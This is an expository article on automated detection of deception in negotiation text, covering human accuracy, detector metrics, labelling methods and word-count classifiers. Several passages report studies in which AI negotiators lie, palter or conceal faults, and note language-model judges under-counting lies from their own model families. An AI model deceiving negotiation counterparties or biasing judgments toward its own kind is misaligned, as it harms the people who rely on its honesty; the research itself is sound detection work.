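# Automated detection of deception in negotiation dialogue and text

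## What deception in a negotiation is, and how often people notice it

Automated deception detection uses computer programs, called detectors, to estimate which messages or speakers are deceptive. A detector gives each message or speaker a score or a verdict. In negotiation research, detectors usually analyze text, such as the chat or e-mails in which two sides bargain over a price or a contract. Psychologists had studied how well people detect deception for decades before anyone automated the task. Researchers now also apply detectors to AI negotiators, which are language models that bargain for a person or firm.

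Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false. It depends on what the speaker believes, so a seller who says a car is in good condition, and mistakenly believes it, is not deceiving the buyer.

### One car, several ways to deceive

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) had people play the seller of a used car. The car drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before at −5 degrees Fahrenheit, but twice in the past year it would not start and needed a mechanic. A buyer asked whether the car had ever had problems. A seller who answers that it never has is lying, which means saying something the speaker believes to be false in order to mislead the listener. A seller who answers that it drives smoothly and started in the cold is paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. If the buyer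 never asks and only remarks that the car seems free of mechanical trouble, a seller who lets the remark stand deceives by omission, which means leaving out a fact that matters to the other side.

In the same sale, the seller may also deceive the buyer about things other than the car. The seller may invent a rival buyer who has offered $6,000, or claim to be unable to go below $5,500 while willing to take $4,800. The seller may also promise to fit new tyres before the handover with no intention of doing so. These three lies could be exposed in quite different ways.

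A reader who has only the transcript can verify very little of this. Whether the car has had problems and whether there is a rival offer are matters of fact, but the evidence is outside the transcript. A repair invoice would refute the lie about the car, but without it, the reader can at best hope that the seller slips and mentions the mechanic a few messages later. Any evidence of the rival offer would be on someone else's phone. The price limit exists only in the seller's mind, and even a sale at $4,900 would not prove the lie, since the seller may have reconsidered. The buyer will eventually find out whether the tyres appear, but not whether the seller meant to fit them when making the promise.

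Omission leaves no words to examine, but paltering leaves evidence in the transcript even though every sentence is true. In the car sale, the buyer asked about past problems and the seller replied about a cold morning. An attentive reader can spot the evasion, but would have to know about the car to tell that it hides a fault.

People can easily tell lying, omission and paltering apart when they know the private facts, which a detector usually doesn't have. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 online participants definitions of the three forms and then nine cases to classify, and the average participant got 7.9 right.

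A detector also has to cope with deception that involves no false statement, which negotiators seem to prefer to lying. Of 184 managers on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School, 52% told Rogers and colleagues that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, 57% that they deceived by omission, and 21% that they lied outright. People may well understate their own lying in a survey, but the preference also appeared in the car sale, where some participants chose between the truth and a lie and others between the truth and a palter. Although the lie carried an 80% chance of a one-dollar bonus and the palter only 60%, 71% of those offered the palter chose it, compared with 55% of those offered the lie. Rogers and colleagues also describe a 1999 simulation of omission by Schweitzer and Croson, in which the seller of a computer knew that its hard drive was faulty. Buyers who did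 not ask direct questions never heard about the fault, so a detector built to find false statements would have nothing to find.

### Scoring a detector on 100 messages

Figures like these count negotiators. A negotiator who lies once may also send dozens of truthful messages, so the share of deceptive messages can be far smaller than the share of deceptive people. The share of deceptive messages is the base rate, and readers need it to interpret every other number about a detector.

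Suppose researchers collect 100 messages and have a label for each one, the record of whether it was in fact deceptive. Five are lies, which makes the base rate 5%. An imaginary detector flags twelve messages, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Truthful messages | 9 | 86 | 95 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Suppose 5 of 100 messages are deceptive, and a detector flags 3 of those and 9 truthful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are deceptive, is 3 of 12, or 25%. Its recall, the share of deceptive messages that it flags, is 3 of 5, or 60%. Its false alarm rate, the share of truthful messages that it flags, is 9 of 95, or about 9.5%. Precision and false alarm rate are easy to confuse. The detector flags fewer than one truthful message in ten, but three in four of its flags are wrong because truthful messages far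 outnumber deceptive ones.

Lie F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for the class of lies, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the table, it is 0.35. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so a program that flagged all 100 messages would have a lie F1 of only about 0.10, with perfect recall but 5% precision.

Accuracy, the share of messages classified correctly, is the most familiar measure but the least useful here. The detector in the table classifies 89 messages correctly. A program that labels every message truthful classifies 95 correctly, so its accuracy is higher, even though it detects no lies and its recall and lie F1 are both zero.

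Many detectors produce a score and let the user choose the score above which a case is flagged. Researchers often evaluate these detectors by AUC, the chance that a random deceptive case scores higher than a random truthful one. For example, five lies and 95 truthful messages make 475 pairs of one lie and one truthful message. If the lie scores higher in 380 of them, the AUC is 0.80, while guessing would give 0.5. Because every pair has one of each, the proportion of lies does not by itself change the AUC. This makes AUC convenient for comparing studies, but users can't work out from it how many flags will be wrong.

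### What people manage without help

The standard estimate of people's ability to detect deception comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis of 206 documents and 24,483 judges. On average, people classified 54% of messages correctly. They correctly identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths. In the table's terms, that is a recall of 47% and a false alarm rate of 39%.

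Accuracy varied little between groups of judges. Among 292 groups, the best averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but fewer than one in seven got above 60%. Police officers, auditors and other presumed experts did no better than laypeople who judged the same messages. Hearing or seeing the speaker did not help much either. Judges did worst with silent video, and those who had only a written transcript did not differ significantly from those who had sound, with or without video. This suggests that people negotiating by chat lose little ability to detect deception by not seeing the other side's face.

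Few of those experiments resemble a negotiation. In a typical one, about 40 people judged 16 speakers, each for less than a minute. Chen and Houser (2016), in *Promises and lies*, came closer with a three-player game. They knew of no earlier study in economics that focused on detecting deception in informal written messages. In the game, A and B could form a partnership that paid each of them $10 instead of $5. B could then stay with A or choose C, who could either cooperate or take everything and leave both A and B with nothing. Before play, C could hand B a handwritten note, and C stood to gain if B believed it. Notes made Bs more likely to choose C. Without notes, 24% did so, compared with 68% and 52% in two versions of the game with notes.

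Chen and Houser then showed all 80 notes to 93 students who had not played. These readers passed a quiz on the rules and earned money for correct answers. They first sorted each note as a promise or as empty talk, and then guessed what its writer had done. They expected writers to keep 71% of the promises, but the writers kept 58%. The readers guessed right on 53% of the promises, no better than chance. Across all the notes they did slightly better than chance, because they rightly trusted promises more than empty talk.

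The readers also relied on the wrong feature. They trusted longer promises more, by about three percentage points for every ten extra words, although broken promises were if anything longer than kept ones, at 18 words on average against 13. Mentioning money was a better predictor, as 58% of broken promises mentioned it and only 19% of kept ones did. With the other features held constant, writers who mentioned money were about 25 percentage points more likely to defect. Yet readers trusted the 22 promises that mentioned money as much as the others, and their guesses about those promises were right only 43% of the time.

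The finding about money comes from 62 promises in a single game, and I don't expect it to hold for car sales, where nearly everyone mentions money.

Chen and Houser's labels also record what writers did, so a broken promise does not prove that its writer planned to break it. The gap between what readers trusted and what writers did is harder to dismiss, because the readers had money at stake and knew the rules.

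### Does context rescue the human judge?

Critics of the 54% figure often complain that laboratory lies are trivial. Graham, in *Deception detection research*, answers that the meta-analysis also included murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies under criminal interrogation, and that accuracy hardly changed. A more damaging complaint is that the judges knew little about the speakers. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which judge and speaker had met beforehand, and they concede that the judges didn't know the speaker's motives and had no time to look anything up.

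Blair, Levine and Shaw addressed this gap in *Content in context improves deception detection accuracy* (2010) with ten studies that gave judges meaningful information about the situation. They concluded, as quoted in Reid's *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), that these judges did significantly better than chance and better than earlier research would predict. Except in the sixth study, only the contextual information varied between conditions, so better reading of body language cannot explain the gain. In Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), Levine put accuracy with useful context at up to 75%. He also cited a 2001 study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campuses.

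In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine (2022) explains the gain by separating cues from content. A cue is something an observer can count, such as the pauses, pronouns or details in a story. Content is what the words mean, and judging it takes background knowledge. For example, a buyer who has seen a car's service history can check whether the details in the seller's account fit it, whereas just counting those details would reveal little.

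Bond and DePaulo warned against excitement over the occasional result of 70%, which they attributed to chance in small tests. Ten studies built around the same factor are harder to dismiss as chance. But context helps only when it gives people something to check a statement against. Chen and Houser's readers knew the rules and the payoffs, and they still could not tell which promises writers would keep. Players of the board game Diplomacy, who know the situation from the inside, also miss most of the lies they receive. So the higher figures probably apply much more to the lie about the car's history than to the lie about the seller's lowest price.

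### The assumption of honesty

People mostly believe what others tell them. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this truth bias and measures it as the share of messages that people judge honest, whether or not they are. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the share was about 56%. In newer experiments reported in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, people judged 59% to 64% of messages honest and were right 50% to 53% of the time. Taking part in the conversation seems to strengthen the bias. After adjusting for other differences between studies, Bond and DePaulo found that people believed about 62% of messages from someone they were talking to, and 56% when they were only watching.

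Tending to believe messages makes sense, because most are true. It also makes people seem better at detecting lies than they are. Hee Sun Park and Levine expressed overall accuracy as a formula: accuracy on truths times the share of truths, plus accuracy on lies times the share of lies. If people judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly, an even mix gives the familiar 54% overall. If only 5% of messages are lies, overall accuracy rises to about 60%, even though people still detect only 47% of the lies.

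At the same two rates, a reader of the 100 messages in the table would catch two or three of the five lies and wrongly doubt 37 truthful messages. Precision would be about 6%, compared with 5% for picking messages at random. This assumes that people judge the same way when lies are rare, which may not be true. A more trusting reader would doubt fewer truthful messages but miss more lies.

Levine recalls a 1990 experiment with Steve McCornack in which warning people about possible deception reduced their truth bias but did not remove it. Across the studies in Bond and DePaulo, groups that caught more lies tended to disbelieve more truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). The groups differed mostly in how readily they judged someone to be lying, and little in how well they told lies from truths. According to research cited in *In their own words*,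 a study of fraud victims, people who expect lies in a given situation can lean towards disbelief. Some used-car buyers surely begin negotiating with that expectation.

Even the 47% may be too high for ordinary bargaining, because the experimenters asked every judge to decide whether each message was a lie, and nobody asks people to do that outside the laboratory. Levine (2026) argues in *Automated Trust* that people do not consider whether a message is true unless something prompts them to. Levine also notes that people mostly discover lies afterwards, through a confession or a piece of evidence. The buyer of the car, for example, might discover the lie only after paying, when the car fails to start.

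## How messages are labelled truthful or deceptive

Training adjusts a detector until its scores match the labels on thousands of messages as closely as possible. If the labels record something other than deception, such as which team a player was on, the detector learns to predict that instead. Its test score won't reveal the problem, because researchers usually take the test labels from the same source.

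Labels can come from the speaker, the speaker's assigned role, private facts, the speaker's later actions, or a language model that reads the conversation.

### Asking the speaker

Only the speaker knows whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake, so the most direct way to label a message is to ask them. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues did this in *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020) with players of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances and betrayal. Seven players compete to capture more than half of the map's 34 supply centres. When armies contest a territory, the larger side wins, so a player who wants to advance usually needs a neighbour's army to support the attack. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same moment, and they don't have to give the support they promised.

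In the study, players chatted through a bot that held each message until its sender had labelled it as truthful or as a lie. The receiver then labelled whether it seemed truthful. The researchers told players that someone who lies typically says what they know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener. Players had to choose one of the two labels, and a long message that mixed truths with a lie counted as a lie.

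Twelve games produced 17,289 messages, of which senders marked 842, or just under 5%, as lies. Receivers suspected about as many messages, but few of those were lies. A receiver's mark therefore records suspicion and cannot replace the sender's. Some messages have no receiver's mark.

The dataset's web page, *Diplomacy*, gives an example of lies that only the sender could identify. Russia opened a conversation by proposing an alliance to Turkey, and soon agreed to keep the Black Sea free of fleets. Russia marked both messages as lies, though an outsider reading the cheerful agreement would have had no grounds for calling it one. Turkey believed both messages, and a year later in the game it was asking Russia to take its fleet out of the Black Sea.

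Payment could have distorted the labels. Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and the winners shared another $24. A further $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the receiver believed. A player could have tried to win that prize by marking truthful messages as lies, so the researchers kept it small and monitored the games. They found nobody who marked more than about a fifth of their messages as lies.

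A subtler labelling error comes from the word "lie". Peskov and colleagues meant to include strategic omissions, but they told players that a lie meant saying something false. A player who misled someone with true statements, known as paltering, could therefore sincerely label the message truthful.

The 842 lies are also a mixed collection. One of them just thanks the receiver for being a terrific ally. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, sorted them by keyword:

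| Category | Typical keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, attack, convoy | 286 |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of the above | 459 |

These figures add up to 824, which leaves 18 lies unaccounted for. The sorting is also crude, because any lie that contains the word "move" or "hold" counts as a deceptive move, even if the false part of the message is about something else. "Withheld information" mostly means that a player falsely claimed not to know something, rather than stayed silent. Still, only about a third of the lies mention a move, which limits any detector that works by calculating who would gain from a proposed move.

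Researchers can also have an AI speaker label its own messages. In one experiment in *The Point of No Return* (2026), an AI seller has a private list of problems with the item, and a buyer asks about them one at a time. The seller writes each reply and separately chooses whether to disclose or conceal the problem, and that choice becomes the label. Replies that hide a problem without saying anything false can therefore be labelled deceptive. But if a reply doesn't match the choice, the label still reflects the choice.

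### Assigning a deceptive role

In the party game Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players, the mafia, secretly eliminate one of the others each night. By day, everyone debates who the mafia are and votes to expel a suspect. Players are assigned to the mafia at random, and researchers can use each player's role as the label.

*The Mafiascum Dataset* (2018) collects text from Mafia games played on an internet forum. For *Putting the Con in Context* (2022), researchers had recruited groups of four to ten people play by text. They treated mafia members as deceptive because the mafia gains when others hold false beliefs, and bystanders as honest because bystanders gain from true ones. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) goes further and defines everything a mafia player says as a lie.

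Labels based on players' assigned roles are easy to collect and don't depend on anyone's honesty or judgement. Random assignment also makes a detector less likely to learn particular players' writing styles instead of signs of lying, because the same person may be in the mafia in one game of Mafia and a bystander in the next. The risk is greater in Diplomacy, where some players lie far more than others.

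The drawback of labelling messages by the sender's role is that every message a player sends in a game gets the same label. If a mafia member says good morning or correctly recalls who voted for whom, the message is labelled deceptive, while a bystander's bluff is labelled honest. Peskov and colleagues call such labels coarse for this reason. In the 28 human games that Kao and colleagues analysed, the average message was six words long, and I doubt that most of those messages contained a lie.

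The rules of the game also fix the base rate. If two of ten players are mafia and all talk equally, 20% of messages count as deceptive regardless of content, about four times the share of lies in the Diplomacy games. A detector trained on role labels can still learn to identify which player is hiding something, but the labels are a poor guide to which messages are lies. Bargaining rarely has roles that determine who deceives, since a buyer can lie as easily as a seller.

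### Comparing statements with private facts

An experimenter who gives one negotiator private information can check whether what that negotiator says about it is true. In some versions of the ultimatum game, for example, one player knows how much money is at stake, tells the other player a figure and offers a share. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. If the first player has $20 to divide and claims to have $10, the experimenter can label the claim a lie without the player admitting it. The same check is possible in a negotiation over a car when the experimenter has told the seller about a fault.

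This method gives firm labels when a statement is as precise as the fact it is checked against, but statements in real bargaining are often vaguer. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), AI buyers and sellers each had a private price limit. One seller, whose limit was $1.32, said an offer of $1.50 "barely covers the flour and time". A language model that knew both limits rated the seller's honesty at zero out of four. The rating is defensible, but the offer was only 18 cents above the limit, and "barely" has no exact meaning. If the seller had said it could not go below $1.60, the claim would have been clearly false.

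The share of deceptive messages also depends heavily on which private facts the researchers check. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines AI firms that bargain in a supply chain. Each buyer was privately either a high or a low type, and high types misrepresented their type in an average of 4.0% of their turns, compared with 1.4% for low types. The study also compared sellers' public claims about fairness with their private reasoning, and the two clashed in 39% of turns for one family of models and 73% for another. These measures cover different sides and different claims, so they aren't directly comparable. But a detector would learn from the first kind of label that deception is rare and from the second that it is routine.

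Researchers also can't identify a lie by checking facts if they don't have the relevant facts. If a seller in an experiment invents a rival bidder, the experimenter can label the claim a lie only because the instructions mention no such person. Researchers studying negotiations outside the laboratory have no instructions to check.

### Watching what the speaker does next

Researchers can label messages by checking whether the speaker later keeps a promise. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, whose data Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) later released, covers 249 online games of Diplomacy with 145,000 messages. The players did not label their messages, so the labels come from their moves. Two players count as friends if they supported each other's armies at least twice in a row, over at least three seasons of the game. A betrayal occurs when one friend attacks the other and at least two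 hostile acts end the friendship. The researchers then matched each betrayal with a friendship of similar length that lasted.

This method works on old records, without the players' help, so the study could cover more than eight times as many messages as the corpus of Peskov and colleagues. Whether an attack happened is also hard to dispute. But the label applies to a relationship rather than to any particular message and, as with the broken promises in Chen and Houser's game, it doesn't distinguish a lie from a change of mind. A friendship that had lasted two seasons in these games had a 35% chance of ending, and it is hard to believe that all the players who broke one had been lying from the start. The opposite error is also possible, because a player who plans a betrayal and never gets the chance looks like a loyal ally.

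Wongkamjan and colleagues used later conduct more narrowly, to check individual messages in a large collection of Diplomacy games without deception labels. Some of the games included Cicero, an AI from Meta that plays at a human level. When a detector flagged a message, human reviewers compared the sender's proposal with the orders the sender finally gave. This ties the label to a single promise, but the researchers acknowledge that it covers only deception that appears in explicit orders. It misses flattery and false rumours about a third player.

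Meta's researchers, answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero sometimes abandons a plan it has discussed because it changes its mind about its moves, but that it does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. If they are right, a reviewer who sees only the messages and the orders would label some of Cicero's sincere proposals as deceptive.

### Asking a language model

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) scored AI agents that bargained over jobs, prices and licences by having a language model read each negotiation and list the lies. The model was given the transcript, both sides' private instructions and a narrow definition of a lie. Inventing a boss whose approval was needed counted as lying, as did misstating a budget or the best alternative to a deal. Vague phrases such as "budget is tight" and errors in arithmetic did not count. Under these rules, paltering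 (misleading someone with true statements) would be labelled honest.

Models can label far more transcripts than people could read closely, and Zhu and colleagues collected over 25,000. However, the labels depend on which model does the judging. When eight models counted lies in the same negotiations, their agreement was 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people also scored 96 of the transcripts. The correlation between a model's lie counts and the average of the two people's counts ranged from 0.21 to 0.76. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, and the researchers then used it as the judge. The two people's counts had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other, so the human standard was not very reliable either.

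Grok and Claude judges found fewer lies in messages from their own model families than other judges did, while GPT judges found more in messages from GPT models. These effects were small and barely changed the ranking of the models.

A judge can also estimate how far a conversation misled the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, call this belief misalignment. For each fact, a language model estimates what the listener believes before and after the conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure is:

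(distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

Suppose a car has had engine trouble, so the true value is 1, and the buyer's belief that it has starts at 0.5. The seller replies only that the car started well in the cold, and the buyer's belief falls to 0.1. The distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so this palter gets a deception score of 0.4.

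Belief misalignment can still miss an omission. If the buyer already puts the chance of a fault in the car at only 0.1, and the seller lets that belief stand, the distance from the truth stays at 0.9 and the score is zero. The measure also rises when a listener misunderstands an honest statement. Even so, it matched human judgments better than four other measures when Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate 60 AI dialogues for deceptiveness, including some from a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.79, while the others ranged from 0.58 to 0.74.

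A detector trained on another model's labels learns to imitate that model, including its mistakes. If both are language models, a high score may mean only that they make the same mistakes.

### How the car sale would be labelled

The used-car sale in the table shows what each labelling method leaves out. The seller denies past problems, palters about the cold start (misleads the buyer with true statements), or lets the buyer's mistaken remark stand. In the last column, the seller sincerely promises new tyres and later decides against them, which is not deception.

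| Source of the label | Denial | Palter | Silence | Sincere promise, later dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's own mark | Deceptive | Up to the seller | No message to mark | Truthful |
| Assigned deceptive role | Deceptive | Deceptive | No message to label | Deceptive |
| Private facts | Deceptive | Truthful | No statement to check | No fact to check |
| Later conduct | No label | No label | No label | Deceptive |
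| Model's verdict, by PieArena's rules | Deceptive | Truthful | No lie | No lie |

Only a label based on the seller's decision, such as a logged choice to conceal a problem, reliably covers the seller's silence. Labels based on later conduct work worst here because they miss all three deceptions and mark the honest promise as deceptive.

### The shortage of labelled bargaining data

The best-known collections of ordinary haggling have no deception labels. In CraigslistBargain, people negotiate the price of items from real advertisements, and in the original Deal or No Deal data they divide up a few objects that each side values differently. In *CaSiNo* (2021), people play campers who divide up food, water and firewood. Its labels cover nine negotiation strategies, such as small talk, but not deception. *NegotiationToM* (2024) adds labels to 395 of these dialogues for what each camper wants,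 believes and intends, but not for deception.

Researchers could derive some of the missing labels from private facts. If a camper claims to need firewood most, but the instructions ranked water first, the claim is false and the camper knew it. This would not work for most of what sellers say in CraigslistBargain, because the participants were acting out a stranger's advertisement. They had no real bicycle, for example, so researchers could not check a seller's claim that its brakes are new.

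Real marketplace chats would be better, but there appears to be no public collection of them with deception labels. To make one, researchers would need to know the condition of the goods, both sides' price limits and what each person intended, though people seldom admit to lying. They would also need permission to publish private conversations. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which combines existing deception datasets, takes its conversations from games such as Mafia and Diplomacy. Wongkamjan and colleagues also used Diplomacy because realistic and thorough training data on deception did not exist.

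AI negotiators have made labelled bargaining messages much easier to produce, because the experimenter writes the instructions for both sides and therefore knows the private facts. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) includes 6,954 messages from AI bargaining, which a language model checked against those facts. Exactly half contain a falsehood, an even split that is convenient for training but doesn't show how often AI negotiators lie. The labels also don't cover statements that are true but misleading.

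## Classifiers based on word choice

The simplest detector to train on labelled messages counts the kinds of words in each message and learns which kinds are more common in deceptive ones. It doesn't check whether the claims in a message are true, such as a seller's claim that a car has never had engine trouble or that there is a rival buyer. It depends on the assumption that people use different kinds of words when they lie, whatever the lie is about.

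### Why lying might change wording

Lies may be worded differently from truthful accounts partly because lying takes mental effort. A liar has to make up a story, keep it consistent with what the listener may already know, and hold back the truth. In *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, Hauch (2015) therefore predicts that lies will be shorter and simpler than truthful accounts, with fewer different words and fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but", "except" and "without". A liar also has to invent the sights, sounds and places that someone describing a real event can recall.

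Hauch also expects liars to distance themselves from what they say. A person who feels guilty about a claim, or has little personal stake in it, may write "I" less often and "he" or "they" more often. Guilt and fear might also lead liars to use more negative words.

Other predictions come from the liar's wish to persuade. In *Untangling a Web of Lies*, Ludwig, van Laer and colleagues (2016) expect deceivers to flatter the reader, argue a little too neatly and quickly adopt the reader's writing style.

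These explanations can predict opposite results. Mental effort should make lies shorter, but a liar who is trying hard to convince someone may write more, so researchers can explain either result afterwards. Much of the theory also concerns accounts of events, such as an alibi. A seller who falsely claims to be unable to go below $5,500 doesn't have to invent a scene, and the lie takes no more effort than the truth. If the theories are right, there is more reason to expect cues in a false story about the car's history than in a false price limit. The theories are also about human minds, so they give little reason to expect the same cues from an AI negotiator.

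### From word counts to a probability

Most researchers count words with existing software. The most common program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), looks up each word in a dictionary that sorts about 2,000 words into 72 categories, such as first-person pronouns or anger. It gives the percentage of the text in each category. The program ignores context, so it counts "hate" as anger even when a seller says they would hate to lose the sale.

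A classifier then has to turn these percentages into a verdict. A common method is logistic regression, which gives each category a weight, multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results. A positive weight means that the category counts towards deception, and a negative weight means that it counts towards truth. The last step converts the total, or score, into a probability between 0 and 1:

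probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%. Training sets the weights.

Suppose the seller of the car writes, "Another buyer offered me $6,000 yesterday. They want to collect it tonight, but I would rather sell it to you." The message has 20 words. Two are first-person pronouns ("me" and "I"), one is a third-person pronoun that refers to people ("they"), and one is a number ("$6,000"). The weights below are invented for illustration.

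| Feature | Value | Invented weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | | −2.0 |
| Words | 20 | +0.02 per word | +0.4 |
| First-person pronouns | 10% | −0.05 per percentage point | −0.5 |
| Third-person pronouns | 5% | +0.12 per percentage point | +0.6 |
| Numbers | 5% | +0.10 per percentage point | +0.5 |
| Score | | | −1.0 |

A score of −1.0 gives a probability of 27%. The classifier would output the same probability if the rival buyer were real, because the words would be identical. If the seller wrote "The buyer wants" instead of "They want", removing the third-person pronoun would lower the probability to about 17%, although the claim would be the same.

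The 27% also depends on how common lies were in the training data. If half of the training messages were lies but only 5% of messages are lies where the classifier is used, the starting value is far too high. Correcting for the lower base rate reduces the probability that the same message is a lie to about 2%.

### Word counts in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is a convenient test of these ideas. The allocator, the player who knows how much money there is to divide, can lie about the total or deceive by not mentioning it. Van Swol, Malhotra and Braun (2012), in *Deception and Its Detection*, had people play with either a friend or a stranger and did not tell anyone to lie. Researchers later used the same design to study allocators' language, and two other experiments counted words in similar games.

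In the game with friends and strangers, allocators had either $5 or $30 to divide. Another experiment gave them $6 and had them talk face to face or by computer chat, and about a third of recipients were deceived. In the remaining experiment, allocators again divided a small sum, and 30% of them lied. The differences in wording were not the same:

| Experiment | Lies | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Friends or strangers, $5 or $30 | More words, numbers, third-person pronouns and profanity | Fewer words, and fewer causation words such as "because" |
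| $6, face to face or by chat | Fewer first-person pronouns, no clear increase in words | Fewer first-person pronouns, more words |
| Small sum, 30% lied | More negations such as "no" and "never" | No clear difference |

The most troublesome conflict between the two experiments' results is over length. In the game with friends and strangers, lies were longer, which the researchers called the Pinocchio effect, and omissions were shorter. In the $6 game, omissions were longer and lies were not. A classifier trained on one experiment would therefore give length the wrong weight for omissions in the other.

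Small samples probably explain part of this. Of the 102 allocators who played with friends or strangers, only seven lied, while 26 deceived by omission and 69 were truthful. Word counts also vary widely. In the $6 game, allocators who used chat wrote 56 words on average, with a standard deviation of 42. With that much variation, the average for seven people would typically be off by about 16 words by chance.

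The researchers also compared at least a dozen language measures in the game with friends and strangers. Even if lying affected none of twelve independent measures, there would be a 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. Profanity is an especially doubtful cue because its use also differed between friends and strangers, and the effect of deception on it depended on whether the allocator faced a friend or a stranger.

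The finding about numbers has some outside support. In Chen and Houser's partnership game, players mentioned money far more often in promises they broke than in promises they kept, and the broken promises were longer. However, both results come from games about small sums of cash, where a player can easily make an honest offer without stating figures. That is harder in a negotiation over a price.

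Suspicion makes length even harder to interpret. Truthful allocators with suspicious partners did not differ significantly from liars in how much they said. Allocators facing suspicious partners also used more negative words and profanity, and in the $6 game they gave more justifications for their offers. An honest seller facing a doubtful buyer may therefore start to write like a liar, at least by these measures. If a buyer asks hard questions and then runs the answers through a classifier, the questions could cause some of its false alarms.

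The experiments provide little evidence that guilt changes word choice. Liars in the small-sum experiment felt guiltier than truthful players, but their feelings had no detectable connection with their language. The $6 experiment found no link between negative emotion and wording either.

Allocators' justifications for their offers were more informative. Liars in the $6 game gave more details about how they had obtained the money. In the small-sum game, liars were more likely to use certain kinds of justification, and truthful players were more likely to say that the offer was fair. Researchers had to read and classify these justifications, because a program that counts pronouns and numbers cannot recognise them.

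### Predicting betrayal in Diplomacy

The ultimatum game lasts a few minutes, whereas *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* looked for changes in language over months, using the online Diplomacy games labeled by players' moves. It compared friendships that ended in betrayal with similar friendships that lasted. It used only messages the two players sent before their last friendly act, while the victim was still cooperating.

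The researchers measured whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative, and used an existing classifier to score politeness. They counted requests, claims, reasons and words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". They also recorded how much each player wrote and looked for words that express opinion or suspicion.

Friendships that ended in betrayal were less balanced. The future betrayer was more positive than the victim and talked less about future plans, and the two players' message counts were less equal. The betrayer was also slightly more polite, but the difference was not statistically significant. Words expressing opinion or suspicion made no difference.

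One exchange shows why victims might miss the signs of betrayal. Germany proposed a joint campaign, and Austria answered, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through." Austria then invaded German territory. The researchers speculate that betrayers sound so positive because they are overcompensating, but many loyal allies must also have answered a good plan with enthusiasm.

The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict betrayal, using 663 seasons from friendships that ended in betrayal and 712 from friendships that lasted. They never split a game's messages between the training and test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the players. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always choosing the larger group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a player who relied on the classifier would still misjudge about four in ten seasons.

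Predicting when the betrayal would come was harder. For friendships known to end in betrayal, the classifier had to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Only 14% of the seasons qualified. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.31, compared with about 0.25 for flagging every season. Of its false alarms, 39% fell within two seasons of the last friendly act.

The cues also changed as the betrayal approached. Betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims became more polite, made more requests and talked more about plans. A detector that used only the betrayer's messages would miss the changes in the victim's. It could also misclassify messages based on politeness, which was slightly higher in betrayers over the whole friendship but lower just before the attack.

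The researchers say that the classifier did better than the players, who failed to see the betrayal coming. This comparison is limited because the data, by design, contain only friendships in which the victim kept cooperating until the end. A player who sensed danger and attacked first would count as the betrayer. The result shows that the messages held some information that victims did not act on, but it does not measure how well players in general can predict betrayal.

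Predicting a betrayal is also different from detecting a lie. The classifier makes one prediction for a whole season of messages and does not identify any false statements. If the betrayer simply changed their mind, the language could reflect a weakening friendship rather than deception. Researchers have tested lie detection more directly by training word-based classifiers on Diplomacy messages labelled by their senders.

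A used-car buyer may have no friendship with the seller to track. The method fits a long relationship with a supplier better, because the buyer can compare the latest messages with months of earlier ones. Even then, less talk of future plans might just mean that the supplier expects to lose the contract.

### False claims in business e-mail

Ludwig and colleagues studied real business messages with much more money at stake. A large technology company ran a reward programme for the firms that sold its products, and these partners claimed rewards of $100 to $100,000 by e-mail. The researchers analysed 8,886 English e-mails about 2,420 requests from 1,320 partners. The partners wrote about half of the e-mails, and the company's account managers wrote the rest.

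Five account managers investigated the requests and rated each from 1 (completely legitimate) to 5 (severely deceptive). They rated 59.5% as legitimate, 33.8% as 2 or 3, and 6.7% as 4 or 5.

Two of the e-mails show that tone can mislead. One partner opened with "Good day!", politely asked for help with a reward and thanked the manager very much. Another began "Is this a joke?" and complained about waiting for more than a month. The managers judged the polite request severely deceptive and the angry one legitimate. The angry partner gave a date and used more personal pronouns, as the theories of distancing and memory predict for someone telling the truth.

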